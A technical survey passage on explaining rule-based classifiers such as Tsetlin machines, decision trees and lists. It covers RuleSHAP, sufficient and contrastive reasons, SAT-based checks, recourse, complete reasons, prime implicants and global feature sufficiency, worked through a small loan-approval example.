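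Shende and colleagues used the word score to compare conventional training with their loss-guided machine, which adjusts its clauses and real-valued weights to reduce an explicit measure of error. On film reviews, the conventional machine's scores for positive sentiment included 1.00 for "greene" and 0.90 for "fez", but only 0.49 for "wonderfully". The loss-guided machine's scores for the same words were 0.46, 0.28 and 0.84. Names like "greene" and "fez" presumably occur in few reviews, so a score that included coverage would probably have ranked them lower in both machines.

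The results for news stories are harder to explain. For the science and technology class, the conventional machine gave its highest score to "nasdaq", while "nasa" scored −0.59. In the loss-guided machine trained with cross-entropy, a standard measure of error, "nasa" scored 1.00 and "nasdaq" 0.06. The two machines had similar accuracy over the four classes (88.9% and 89.7%). Shende and colleagues take the difference in scores as evidence that the loss-guided machine gives more accurate interpretations. But the class with the highest vote sum wins, so a word that lowers the sum for science can still favour science if it lowers the other sums more, an effect that scores for one class at a time can't show.

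### RuleSHAP

Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, object to two parts of RuleFit's importance formula. One is that it splits a rule's importance equally among the rule's features. Suppose $x_2$ and $x_3$ follow the standard normal distribution, and a rule requires $x_2<3$ and $x_3\ge 0$. The condition on $x_2$ is almost always true, so the rule is practically the same as $x_3\ge 0$. If the rule's coefficient is 1, its importance is about 0.5, and RuleFit gives 0.25 to each feature, although $x_2$ hardly matters. For a rule that fires, an equal split agrees with the Shapley value if the features are independent and all the conditions are equally likely to hold, but here the two conditions have very different probabilities.

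They also object to the absolute values. In a model that consists of $x_1$ plus a rule that adds 1 when $x_1<-1$, the rule partly cancels the effect of low values of $x_1$. RuleFit still adds the rule's importance to that of the linear term, so the total rises from 1 to about 1.37. Absolute values also make statistical tests difficult. The scores can't be negative, so an uncertainty interval for an irrelevant feature can't extend to both sides of zero.

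RuleSHAP, their alternative, keeps the weighted sum of rules but replaces the importance formula with Shapley values. It first fits a linear model, then grows trees to find rules for what that model leaves unexplained. To reduce overfitting, it grows the final trees on artificial outcomes, drawn at random around the predictions of an earlier set of trees. It then turns every combination of the conditions on a path into a candidate rule, so a tree that tests for a guarantor before income does provide the rule a by itself. A path with three conditions gives seven rules, compared with three in RuleFit. (A different method of the same name, in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025), instead uses SHAP values to help extract rules.)

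The next step is a Bayesian regression, which produces many plausible sets of coefficients instead of one. Its horseshoe prior shrinks weak coefficients strongly towards zero and barely changes strong ones. *Tree Ensembles with Rule Structured Horseshoe Regularization* (Nalenz and Villani, 2018) had already added such a prior to RuleFit. Spadaccini and colleagues control the shrinkage of rules and linear terms separately, because many useless rules could otherwise suppress real linear effects.

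For each set of coefficients, RuleSHAP uses an exact formula to compute every rule's Shapley values, then adds them across rules. This works because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of its terms' Shapley values. The results are signed and include rules with negative coefficients. They also depend on the data, because the formula averages over the people in the dataset. Each person's values vary across the sets of coefficients, and this spread gives an uncertainty interval.

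Spadaccini and colleagues fitted RuleSHAP to health data from 10,000 people in the Netherlands and added four columns of random noise as a check. The noise columns got values near zero, none of them significant. They found that the effect of age on cholesterol differs between the sexes, most clearly above age 52. In simulations, RuleSHAP separated real features from noise better than two other Bayesian methods. With small samples, however, it missed a feature with a purely nonlinear effect because there was too little evidence to build reliable rules.

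The main drawback is running time. On a computing cluster, fitting one model took about 40 minutes for 300 observations, six hours for 1,000 and almost five days for 5,000. The time grows roughly with the square of the number of observations up to about 10,000, and linearly after that. These runs drew 20,000 samples of the coefficients to be safe, and Spadaccini and colleagues expect that fewer would usually be enough. The time goes into fitting the regression, which someone who already has a trained Tsetlin machine doesn't need. The Shapley formula works for any rule that joins separate conditions with "and", so they can apply it directly to the clauses behind the vote sum.

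## Sufficient and contrastive reasons for a single decision

The scores above depend on how the rules are written, and most of them concern the vote sum. An applicant who asks "Why did I get the loan?" is asking about the label, and the most direct answer is a short list of facts that guarantee it. Researchers in automated reasoning define such answers only by which inputs get which label, so rewriting the rules without changing any decision leaves the answers the same.

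### Two kinds of reason

Take an input x with label f(x). A set of features S guarantees the label if every input that agrees with x on S has the same label:

$$\text{for every } z:\quad \big(z_i=x_i \text{ for all } i\in S\big)\ \Rightarrow\ f(z)=f(x).$$

A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the label and has no smaller subset that does. It is also called an abductive explanation or a PI-explanation.

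The second kind of reason concerns what would have to be different. A set of features Y can change the label if some input that agrees with x everywhere outside Y has a different label:

$$\text{for some } z:\quad \big(z_i=x_i \text{ for all } i\notin Y\big)\ \text{and}\ f(z)\neq f(x).$$

A contrastive reason is a set that can change the label and has no smaller subset that can. Here are both kinds for four loan applicants:

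| Applicant | Label | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (1,1,0) | approve | {a,b} | {a}, {b} |
| 2: (1,1,1) | approve | {a,b}, {a,c} | {a}, {b,c} |
| (1,0,0) | refuse | {b,c} | {b}, {c} |
| (0,0,0) | refuse | {a}, {b,c} | {a,b}, {a,c} |

The guarantor had a local literal count of 1 for both approved applicants, but it is a contrastive reason by itself only for Applicant 1. For Applicant 2, it is a contrastive reason only together with collateral. The refused applicant (1,0,0) had counts of zero throughout, yet the lack of both a guarantor and collateral is enough for the refusal, whatever the income.

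When features are Boolean, a contrastive reason also specifies the change that reverses the decision, since each feature has only one other value. When features have more than two values, the reason doesn't specify which new values would reverse it. In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026), a small decision tree classes an overweight patient over 55 with blood type A as susceptible to a disease. Weight and blood type together form a contrastive reason. Changing them to normal weight and type O reverses the decision, but changing them to underweight and type AB does not.

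### Why each kind determines the other

A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one member with each of them. It is minimal if it stops being a hitting set when we remove any member. The sufficient reasons for a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive reasons, and the contrastive reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its sufficient reasons. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, traces the result to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems.

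A set of features S guarantees the label exactly when changing the features outside S cannot change the label. If S shares no feature with some contrastive reason, the label can change while S stays fixed, so S does not guarantee it. Conversely, if S does not guarantee the label, the features outside S contain a minimal set that can change it, and this set is a contrastive reason that shares no feature with S. So the sets that guarantee the label are the hitting sets of the contrastive reasons, and the minimal ones are the sufficient reasons. Exchanging "guarantees" and "can change" in this argument shows that the contrastive reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons.

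For Applicant 2, a set that hits both {a} and {b,c} must contain a and at least one of b and c, so the smallest such sets are {a,b} and {a,c}.

A feature is relevant to a decision if it occurs in at least one sufficient reason. It then also occurs in at least one contrastive reason, because a sufficient reason is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive reasons, and a feature that occurred in none of them could be removed. Collateral is relevant for Applicant 2 but irrelevant for Applicant 1, although RuleFit gave it a local score of 1/4 for Applicant 1. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use relevance as a standard for judging SHAP scores in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. A feature is necessary if it occurs in every sufficient reason. By the same duality, changing a necessary feature alone can change the label. Income is necessary for both approved applicants.

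### The reason and the rule that fired

When a rule-based model makes a decision, the rule that fired may contain literals that are not needed to explain it. For the applicant (1,0,1), who has income and collateral, the path through the loan tree is a, ¬b, c. The only sufficient reason is {a,c}, which omits ¬b.

Longer rules can have more literals that the prediction does not need. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* gives a decision list for the function (x₁∧x₂)∨(x₃∧x₄) in which a rule with four literals fires on the input (1,0,1,1), although x₃ and x₄ are enough. Careful training does not prevent this. Marques-Silva examines a tree with five features, produced by an algorithm for finding optimal trees, in which one path tests all five features although two of them guarantee the label. There are also trees in which a path tests every feature although one would be enough.

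In a decision list, the rule that fired may also have too few literals. For example, the loan list's rule "if c, approve" leaves out the income that the applicant (1,0,1) also needs. A learned Tsetlin machine may have no single rule to read, because dozens of clauses can fire at once.

Sufficient reasons also pass the rewriting test that the scores failed. For the lender who looks only at income, {a} is the sole sufficient reason for every applicant, whether or not we split the clauses. For the XOR machine it is {a,b}, so sufficient reasons distinguish two machines that the net literal counts could not distinguish.

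### Deleting features one at a time

A simple algorithm finds one sufficient reason. It starts with all the features, which together guarantee the label, and tries to drop each one in turn. If the remaining features still guarantee the label, the feature stays out. Otherwise the algorithm restores it. For Applicant 1 it goes like this:

1. Drop collateral. The inputs with a = 1 and b = 1 are (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), and the lender approves both, so collateral stays out.
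2. Drop the guarantor. Only a = 1 remains, and the lender refuses (1,0,0), so the guarantor comes back.
3. Drop income. Only b = 1 remains, and the lender refuses (0,1,0), so income comes back.

The result is {a,b}. One pass is enough because if a set of fixed features guarantees the label, fixing more features cannot change it. The guarantor was needed even when income was also fixed, so it would be needed in any smaller set. As Marques-Silva points out, the number of tests therefore grows linearly with the number of features, while the number of subsets grows exponentially. A similar procedure finds a contrastive reason by starting with all the features free to vary and fixing them one by one, as long as the label can still change.

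The order of deletion determines which reason results. For the applicant (0,0,0), dropping income first leads to {b,c}, while dropping the guarantor first leads to {a}. Both are minimal in the sense that no feature can be dropped from either, but {b,c} is twice as long as {a}. Finding the shortest reason requires a harder search.

### Testing whether a set guarantees the label

Each deletion requires a test, and how much computation it takes depends on the type of model. For a decision tree the test is easy. We follow the input's branch wherever the tree tests a fixed feature and both branches wherever it tests a free one. The fixed features guarantee the label if every leaf we reach has that label. With income and collateral fixed for (1,0,1), we pass the income check, follow both branches at the guarantor, and reach "approve" on each.

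For a DNF, the difficulty depends on the label. To guarantee a refusal, the fixed features must make at least one literal false in every clause, which we can check clause by clause. To guarantee an approval, some clause must fire however the free features turn out, and it need not be the same clause each time. We can ask the opposite question: can the free features take values that stop every clause? For the loan formula (a∧b)∨(a∧c) with only income fixed, this means making

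$$a\wedge(\neg a\vee\neg b)\wedge(\neg a\vee\neg c)$$

true. Setting b = c = 0 does so, and income alone is not enough. If we also fix b = 1, no values work, and {a,b} guarantees the approval.

Questions of this form are satisfiability questions. They can take exponential time, but programs called SAT solvers often answer large ones quickly. A solver either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) uses such a solver to compute reasons, so the deletion algorithm can be used on any model that can be translated into a suitable logic.

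For a decision list, the question is instead whether a rule for the other label can fire when none of the earlier rules does. This can be hard to determine for both labels. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find even one sufficient reason for a decision list's prediction.

Voting does not make the problem easier. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) showed in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* how to turn any DNF with n clauses into a random forest, in which decision trees vote and the majority wins. Each clause becomes a tree that votes for label 1 when the clause fires, and another n − 1 trees always vote for label 1, so one firing clause is enough for a majority. A voting machine can imitate a DNF similarly if we make the DNF's clauses positive and add the negative clauses a and ¬a, exactly one of which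 fires on every input. The vote sum is then at least 0 exactly when some clause of the DNF fires. A fast exact test for voting clauses would therefore also be a fast test for DNF.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, found that the number of voters matters more than their size. With a few decision trees, checking a set takes polynomial time. With many trees, the check is intractable in general, even if each tree has a small constant size. A Tsetlin machine resembles the many-tree case because it has hundreds of voters, each a clause that we could write as a small tree.

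### A cheap check for voting clauses

There is, however, a quick check that works in one direction. Once we fix the features in S, some clauses are certain to fire because S makes all their literals true. Others cannot fire because S makes at least one of their literals false. The rest may or may not fire. For label 1, the worst that could happen is that only the certain positive clauses fire, together with every negative clause that still can. If $w_j$ is the weight of clause j, the vote sum can therefore never fall below

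$$L(S)=\sum_{\substack{j\ \text{positive}\\ \text{certain to fire}}}w_j\;-\sum_{\substack{j\ \text{negative}\\ \text{still able to fire}}}w_j .$$

If L(S) ≥ 0, the set S guarantees label 1. For S to guarantee label 0, the negative clauses certain to fire must strictly outweigh the positive clauses that can still fire, because a tie counts as label 1. Each check takes one pass through the literals.

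For Applicant 1, fixing {a,b} makes a∧b certain to fire and rules out both negative clauses, so L = 1 and the approval is guaranteed. If we fix only a, no positive clause is certain to fire and ¬b∧¬c can still fire, so L = −1. Fixing only b also gives L = −1, because ¬a can still fire. The deletion algorithm with this check returns {a,b}, which is correct.

However, the quick check can fail even when the fixed features guarantee the decision. In the split version of the income-only lender, an applicant with a guarantor but no income is refused whatever the value of b, since one of ¬a∧b and ¬a∧¬b always fires when income is missing. But neither clause is certain to fire until we also fix b, so the check gives 0 against 0 and fails. The deletion algorithm then returns {a,b}, which guarantees the refusal but includes the guarantor, who has no influence on it. The quick check therefore brings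 back some of the dependence on how the lender words the rules. We can remove this dependence by using a SAT solver whenever the quick check fails.

### Experiments with lists, forests and Tsetlin machines

In practice, solvers can find these reasons quickly for decision lists. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* tests 360 lists trained on 72 datasets, with between 6 and 2,055 rules each. On a laptop, the solver listed all the sufficient and contrastive reasons for every input in each dataset within 30 minutes per list. Sufficient reasons averaged from 1 to 15.8 literals, while contrastive reasons never averaged more than 2.8. Most inputs had one sufficient reason and many contrastive ones. Duality explains this pattern, because if the only sufficient reason has ten features, each of the ten is a contrastive reason by itself.

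Izza and Marques-Silva tested random forests of 100 trees, with depths from 3 to 8, on 32 datasets. Their program found one sufficient reason in less than a second on average for all but three datasets, and the slowest cases had many classes. Anchor, a popular tool that looks for such reasons by sampling, without guaranteeing its results, took 14 times as long on average.

Boosted trees add up numerical scores instead of counting votes. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes how to encode them in a logic that includes arithmetic. MaxSAT, a form of satisfiability with an objective to maximize, can also represent the comparison of class scores and makes finding reasons efficient, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). The decision-list paper cites earlier experiments with boosted trees, which also found that contrastive reasons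 were shorter and more numerous than sufficient ones.

For Tsetlin machines, Przybysz, Bhattarai and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Properties of Tsetlin Machines*, built the encoding that such a test needs. They introduce one variable for each clause, which is true exactly when the clause fires, and further variables that keep running totals of the votes on each side. They used it to test robustness, meaning whether changing at most ε bits can change the label. An input passes exactly when it has no contrastive reason of ε features or fewer. For handwritten digits, they checked each digit's machine separately on 200 images, with a limit of 300 seconds per test:

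| Clauses | Solved, ε = 1 | Average time | Solved, ε = 3 | Solved, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 0.9 s | 162 | 124 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 2.8 s | 57 | 12 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 13.9 s | 7 | 0 |

On each of the two larger machines, 184 of the 200 images passed the one-bit test, so the other 16 had a contrastive reason consisting of a single pixel. Film reviews were more fragile. On a machine with 1,000 clauses and 5,000 possible words, adding or removing one word could change the label of 44 out of 100 reviews. The results are slightly uncertain for tied votes, because the paper's definition assigns them to label 0 and the encoding assigns them to label 1.

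These times do not apply directly to sufficient reasons, because a robustness test allows a few changes anywhere, whereas a sufficiency test fixes some features and lets the others vary without limit. The solver then does not have to count changes, but it may have to rule out far more inputs. For a digit, the deletion algorithm would need 784 tests, one per pixel, which would take about 40 minutes at three seconds each. The quick check could replace many of these tests.

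### Recourse and the margin of a decision

A refused applicant may want advice on what to change, which researchers call recourse. Contrastive reasons are a natural starting point. The applicant (1,0,0) can get the loan by finding a guarantor or by offering collateral. Either change alone raises the vote sum to 1, and both together raise it to 2. The larger margin may be safer if the lender later retrains the machine or the applicant's circumstances change a little.

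Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines*, build this idea into a method called TRUST. The user chooses a target confidence τ, and the method looks for the smallest change to the input that brings the model's confidence M close to it:

$$\min_{x'} d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad |M(x')-\tau|\le\varepsilon,$$

where d measures the size of the change. The confidence comes from a probabilistic Tsetlin machine, in which every literal belongs to a clause only with some probability. The program samples many versions of the clauses and combines their predictions. It searches for x′ with Bayesian optimization, a method that uses earlier trials to decide which input to try next.

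In an example about survival after breast cancer surgery, the patient was 56 and had nine affected lymph nodes. An important clause for survival requires an age of at most 73 and at most four affected nodes. TRUST proposed an otherwise identical patient with four affected nodes at τ = 0.5, and one with two at τ = 0.85. Both satisfy the clause, but the limit has a probability of about 0.225 of tightening from four nodes to three, and the clause would then no longer fire for the patient with four. The clauses show why the case with two nodes is more secure. The example is less convincing as recourse, since patients cannot choose how many of their lymph nodes are affected.

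Abeyrathna and colleagues tested TRUST on four small datasets, with ten inputs from each. At τ = 0.85, all the slightly perturbed copies of its proposed inputs kept the desired label on three datasets, and 92.5% did on the fourth. The results at τ = 0.5 are weaker. On two datasets the average confidence was below 0.5, so many of the proposed changes presumably did not reverse the decision. On the survival data it was 0.88, far from the target, and the proposed changes were larger than those for τ = 0.85, so the search had evidently missed better options. The two rival methods explained a neural network instead of the Tsetlin machine, so the comparison mixes differences between methods with differences between models. The proof that the search eventually finds the best change assumes that confidence varies continuously with the input, but confidence jumps in a model that uses only whether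 values pass certain thresholds.

Sufficient reasons can also guarantee a margin. Applicant 2's approval has two sufficient reasons, each with two features, but to guarantee a vote sum of at least 2, we have to fix all three features. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* extends logic-based reasons from a model's predicted class to its confidence.

### Many reasons, long reasons and impossible inputs

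A decision may have hundreds of sufficient reasons. Ji and Darwiche listed all of them for random forests on 19 datasets. The average number per decision was below 10 for most datasets, but 132 for one and 761 for another, a set of radar readings with 34 features. A user shown only one of these reasons doesn't see the alternatives, and which one is shown may depend only on the order of deletion.

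A program could report the shortest reason, but finding it takes a lot of computation. Bassan and colleagues show that this problem is NP-complete for a single decision tree and belongs to a class that is probably harder still for large ensembles. Several reasons may also tie for shortest, as they do for Applicant 2. The program could also report the necessary features, or combine all the reasons in one formula, called the complete reason. Contrastive reasons are often better for a user who wants a short answer. In Ji and Darwiche's forests, the smallest number of features that could reverse a decision averaged between 1 and 1.9, depending on the dataset.

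Length is also a problem, since few people can keep fifteen conditions in mind. We can shorten a reason by requiring only a high probability of the same decision, rather than a guarantee. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, 3/4 of those with verified income get the loan. Verified income alone would then explain an approval if we required a probability of at least 70%. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) studies such reasons.

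With a probabilistic guarantee, the deletion algorithm no longer works in one pass, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. For the applicant (1,0,1), fixing income gives 3/4, but fixing income and the missing guarantor gives only 1/2. Suppose the algorithm tries to drop collateral first. The probability falls to 1/2, so it keeps collateral. It then drops the guarantor, fails to drop income, and stops at {a,c}, although {a} would be enough. Repeating the pass finds {a} here, but in general it ensures only that no single feature can be dropped, and a much smaller subset may still qualify. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) deals with sets of this weaker type. The probabilities are easy to compute for a tree but intractable for large ensembles, where sampling can estimate them. Unlike an absolute guarantee, they also depend on the mix of applicants.

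One weakness of a guarantee over all inputs is that it covers inputs that cannot exist. Suppose a lender encodes years in a job with two thermometer bits, "at least 1" and "at least 2", and the only approval clause requires both. For someone with five years, the sufficient reason consists of both bits. One of the contrastive reasons is "at least 1" alone, but changing only that bit gives an impossible code. If we require that "at least 2" implies "at least 1", the second bit is both the only sufficient reason and the only contrastive one. Constraints like this can shorten sufficient reasons, because the guarantee has fewer inputs to cover, and they remove contrastive reasons that nobody could act on.

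SAT solvers accept such conditions as additional parts of the formula. The decision-list experiments used a simple one, which required each feature to have exactly one value. Other constraints are harder to write down, so *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) extracts them from the data. The guarantee then depends on the constraints being true, and a pattern that holds in the training data may fail for a new applicant.

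The choice of constraints can also affect how we judge other tools. Marques-Silva reports a check of Anchor's explanations for boosted trees on five datasets. On a lending dataset, 97% of the explanations were correct sufficient reasons, but on the other four datasets, between 80.5% and 99.7% failed to guarantee the label. That check treated every combination of feature values as possible. Anchor did better on average in a later check that used background knowledge.

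## The complete reason and explanations of a whole model

The deletion algorithm finds one sufficient reason, and the order of deletion determines which one. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines the complete reason for a decision as all its sufficient reasons joined with "or". The only sufficient reason for Applicant 1's approval is {a,b}, so the complete reason is a∧b. For Applicant 2, it is (a∧b)∨(a∧c), which simplifies to a∧(b∨c). The complete reason is useful because we can often compute it without first listing the sufficient reasons, which may number in the millions.

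### Quantifying literals

Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, obtain the complete reason with an operation on formulas. Write f|ℓ for what remains of the formula f when we set the literal ℓ to true. The universal quantification of ℓ is

$$\forall \ell\cdot f=(\ell\vee f|\neg\ell)\wedge f|\ell .$$

An input satisfies the new formula if it satisfies f and still does after we make ℓ true. The operation therefore removes the inputs that satisfy f only because ℓ is false.

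To explain an approval, we quantify every literal of the applicant, in any order. To explain a refusal, we do the same with ¬f. Applicant 1 has the literals a, b and ¬c, and f is a∧(b∨c):

$$\begin{aligned}\forall a\cdot f&=(a\vee 0)\wedge(b\vee c)=a\wedge(b\vee c)\\ \forall b\cdot f&=(b\vee(a\wedge c))\wedge a=a\wedge(b\vee c)\\ \forall \neg c\cdot f&=(\neg c\vee a)\wedge(a\wedge b)=a\wedge b\end{aligned}$$

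The first two steps leave the formula unchanged. The third removes the applicant (1,0,1), who gets the loan only because of collateral, which Applicant 1 doesn't have. For Applicant 2, the third literal is c instead of ¬c, and ∀c·f = (c∨(a∧b))∧a = a∧(b∨c). This is the original formula, so the complete reason for Applicant 2 is the entire lending policy.

We can use a shortcut when a formula is in conjunctive normal form (CNF), where "and" joins groups of literals and "or" joins the literals within each group. We delete every literal that the input does not have. The policy a∧(b∨c) is already in CNF, and deleting c gives a∧b for Applicant 1. For the applicant (1,0,0), deleting ¬a from the refusal formula (¬a∨¬b)∧(¬a∨¬c) gives ¬b∧¬c.

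The complete reason also contains the contrastive reasons. Darwiche and Ji (2022) show in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* that these are the groups in the complete reason's CNF, after we add every group that follows from the formula and remove any that contains a smaller one. For Applicant 2, the complete reason a∧(b∨c) gives the contrastive reasons {a} and {b,c}. Multiplying out the brackets gives the sufficient reasons {a,b} and {a,c}.

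### A short formula for a million reasons

For a decision tree, Darwiche and Ji write the complete reason straight from the tree. A leaf becomes "true" if it has the label we want to explain and "false" otherwise. At each test, let ℓ be the input's literal for the tested feature. Then

$$R(\text{test})=R(\text{branch taken})\wedge\big(\ell\vee R(\text{other branch})\big).$$

At each test, a reason must guarantee the label along the branch that the input takes. It must also either fix the tested feature or guarantee the label along the other branch. In the loan tree, the collateral test gives c for Applicant 2, the guarantor test then gives b∨c, and the income test gives a∧(b∨c). For Applicant 1, the collateral test gives "false", because an applicant without collateral is refused there. The guarantor test then gives b, and the income test gives a∧b.

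Each test adds one literal and each branch appears once, so the time and the length of the formula grow linearly with the tree. The number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially. Suppose a lender checks for 20 documents in turn. At the first missing document, the lender asks for one particular substitute, and approves the loan if the applicant has it and refuses otherwise. Anyone with all 20 documents gets the loan. The tree has 40 tests. For an applicant with every document xᵢ and every substitute yᵢ, the complete reason is

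$$(x_1\vee y_1)\wedge(x_2\vee y_2)\wedge\dots\wedge(x_{20}\vee y_{20}).$$

This formula has 40 literals in 20 pairs. A sufficient reason contains one literal from each pair, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sufficient reasons. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) gives evidence that listing all the sufficient reasons is hard for decision trees, even apart from the length of the list.

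The formula is enough to answer many questions. It is easy to evaluate because its only literals are those of the input. To check whether a feature is necessary, for example, we set its literal to false and the others to true. If the formula becomes false, the feature is in every sufficient reason.

Darwiche and Hirth use a similar test for bias. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender, could reverse it. A decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. Suppose having a guarantor (b) is protected, because access to one depends on family wealth. Setting b to false and the other literals to true makes a∧b false, so Applicant 1's approval is biased. The same setting leaves a∧(b∨c) true, so Applicant 2's approval is not biased. However, one of Applicant 2's sufficient reasons contains the guarantor, and Darwiche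 and Hirth prove that this implies the classifier makes a biased decision about somebody.

The quantification of Darwiche and Marquis can also find every applicant whose decision depends on having a guarantor. Quantifying both b and ¬b gives a∧c, which describes the applicants who get the loan with or without a guarantor. Applicant 1 is the only approved applicant outside this group. The same calculation for refusals finds (1,0,0), who would have got the loan with a guarantor.

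All this depends on having the classifier in a suitable form. Darwiche and Hirth's method runs in linear time on a family of circuits that includes ordered binary decision diagrams, which resemble trees but let branches merge. Negating a DNF for approval immediately gives the CNF for refusal, but not the CNF for approval. A Tsetlin machine must first be translated, and the result can be exponentially larger than the machine.

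### Features with more than two values

Suppose the lender records income as none, part-time or full-time, and accepts either of the last two. For a feature with values x₁, …, xₙ, Darwiche and Marquis extend the definition to

$$\forall x_i\cdot f=f|x_i\wedge\bigwedge_{j\neq i}(x_i\vee f|x_j).$$

For an applicant with full-time income, a guarantor and collateral, the complete reason is "full-time income, and a guarantor or collateral". This is correct, but it suggests that the applicant needed to work full time.

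*A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) avoids this by replacing the operation with f|xᵢ∧f. The result, called the general reason, can include sets of values that contain the applicant's own. Here it is "part-time or full-time income, and a guarantor or collateral". The general version of a contrastive reason also shows which changes would reverse the decision. The ordinary version lists only income, although moving from full-time to part-time work would not reverse the decision. The general version is "part-time or full-time income", which an applicant can violate only by having no income.

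The extra detail can distinguish classifiers. Ji and Darwiche compare two versions of their disease classifier. Both classify the overweight patient with blood type A as susceptible. The ordinary sufficient reasons are identical, but the general ones show that the first classifier would have treated type B like type A, and the second would have treated type O like type A.

We can also one-hot encode the income levels and require exactly one bit to be 1. Then a 0 in the "none" bit shows that the applicant has some income, and it can replace "full-time" in a sufficient reason. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) proves that every sufficient reason we find without such a constraint contains one we would find with it.

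### The shortest general rules

A clause is an implicant of a label if the classifier gives that label to every input that satisfies the clause. The implicant is prime if removing any literal would make it no longer an implicant. The loan policy has the prime implicants a∧b and a∧c for approval, and ¬a and ¬b∧¬c for refusal. The sufficient reasons for a decision are the prime implicants that the input satisfies. Applicant 1 satisfies only a∧b, while Applicant 2 satisfies both prime implicants for approval. The four prime implicants thus provide the reasons for all eight applicants.

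The clauses of the handwritten loan machine are these same four rules, but learned clauses need not be prime. The loan tree's a∧¬b∧c is an implicant with a superfluous literal. In a voting machine, a clause may not even be an implicant. For example, a machine with positive clauses a and b, each of weight 1, and negative clauses ¬a and ¬b, each of weight 2, approves only applicants with both features. Its only prime implicant for approval is a∧b, but no clause contains both literals, and neither positive clause is enough for approval.

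Replacing the learned clauses with prime implicants removes unnecessary literals without changing any label. Literal counts also stop depending on how the clauses are written, because the full set of prime implicants depends only on the function. For the income-only lender, the split clauses a∧b and a∧¬b reduce to a, and the guarantor's count falls to zero. But the prime implicants don't record the votes, so we can't tell from them that Applicant 2 has a larger margin than Applicant 1, or that training produced many copies of one clause and few of another.

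The full set of prime implicants may also be enormous. The 40-test tree has at least 1,048,576 for approval, since every sufficient reason in that example is a prime implicant. A program can instead look for a few prime implicants that together give the right labels, but Darwiche and Hirth warn that such a selection may omit reasons. Suppose a lender approves people who have verified income (a) and a guarantor (b), and people who lack verified income but have collateral (c), which gives (a∧b)∨(¬a∧c). These two rules decide every application correctly. But anyone with both a guarantor and collateral gets the loan whether or not their income is verified, so b∧c is a third prime implicant. Someone who has all three features has the sufficient reasons {a,b} and {b,c}, and the two-rule version contains only the first.

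To find a particular applicant's reasons, we can delete from a DNF every clause that contains a literal the applicant lacks, but this is reliable only if the DNF contains every prime implicant. With the loan tree's formula, (a∧b)∨(a∧¬b∧c), deletion leaves only a∧b for Applicant 2 and misses {a,c}. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives a recursive method that finds both. To find the reasons that omit the guarantor, we require approval both with and without one, which gives a∧c. To find the others, we assume a guarantor, which makes income sufficient, and add b to get a∧b.

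### Features that matter to the whole model

A global explanation can also be a set of features instead of a set of rules. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) define three properties over all inputs. A set of features is globally sufficient if any two inputs that agree on it get the same label. A feature is globally necessary if it belongs to every sufficient reason for every input, so changing it alone always changes the label. A feature is globally redundant if it belongs to no minimal sufficient reason for any input.

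| Classifier | Smallest globally sufficient set | Globally necessary | Globally redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan policy | a, b, c | None | None |
| Income-only lender | a | a | b, c |
| XOR of a and b | a, b | a, b | None |

A model has only one minimal globally sufficient set of features, although a single decision may have many minimal sufficient reasons. Suppose S and T are both globally sufficient, and the inputs x and z agree on the features that S and T share. Then some third input agrees with x on S and with z on T. It must have the same label as both x and z, so the shared features are also globally sufficient. The deletion algorithm therefore reaches the same set whatever order it tests the features in. This set contains exactly the features that are necessary for at least one decision, and all the others are globally redundant.

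The proof assumes that the third input can exist. If two bits are always equal, as when a dataset contains the same feature twice, either bit may be enough, and there are two minimal sets. Thermometer bits could cause a similar problem.

Income is not globally necessary for the loan policy, even though nobody gets a loan without it, because the definition also covers refusals, and someone without a guarantor or collateral is refused whatever their income. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2025) uses a notion closer to ordinary speech, a condition that every input with a given label satisfies. For approval, a = 1 is such a condition, but refused applicants share no informative condition. The conditions can also compare features, so for the XOR machine, a ≠ b describes label 1 exactly. If being male were a condition for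 approval, that would reveal a bias.

### Local and global reasons compared by difficulty

Bassan and colleagues found that explaining a whole model is harder than explaining a single decision for some kinds of model but not for others. They studied free binary decision diagrams (a generalization of decision trees), perceptrons (which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold) and neural networks with several layers. In the table, "easy" means solvable in polynomial time. A SAT solver can attempt an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem with a single query. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ are probably harder still, and #P problems require counting solutions.

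| Question | Diagrams: local / global | Perceptrons: local / global | Neural networks: local / global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | Easy / easy | Easy / coNP-complete | coNP-complete / coNP-complete |
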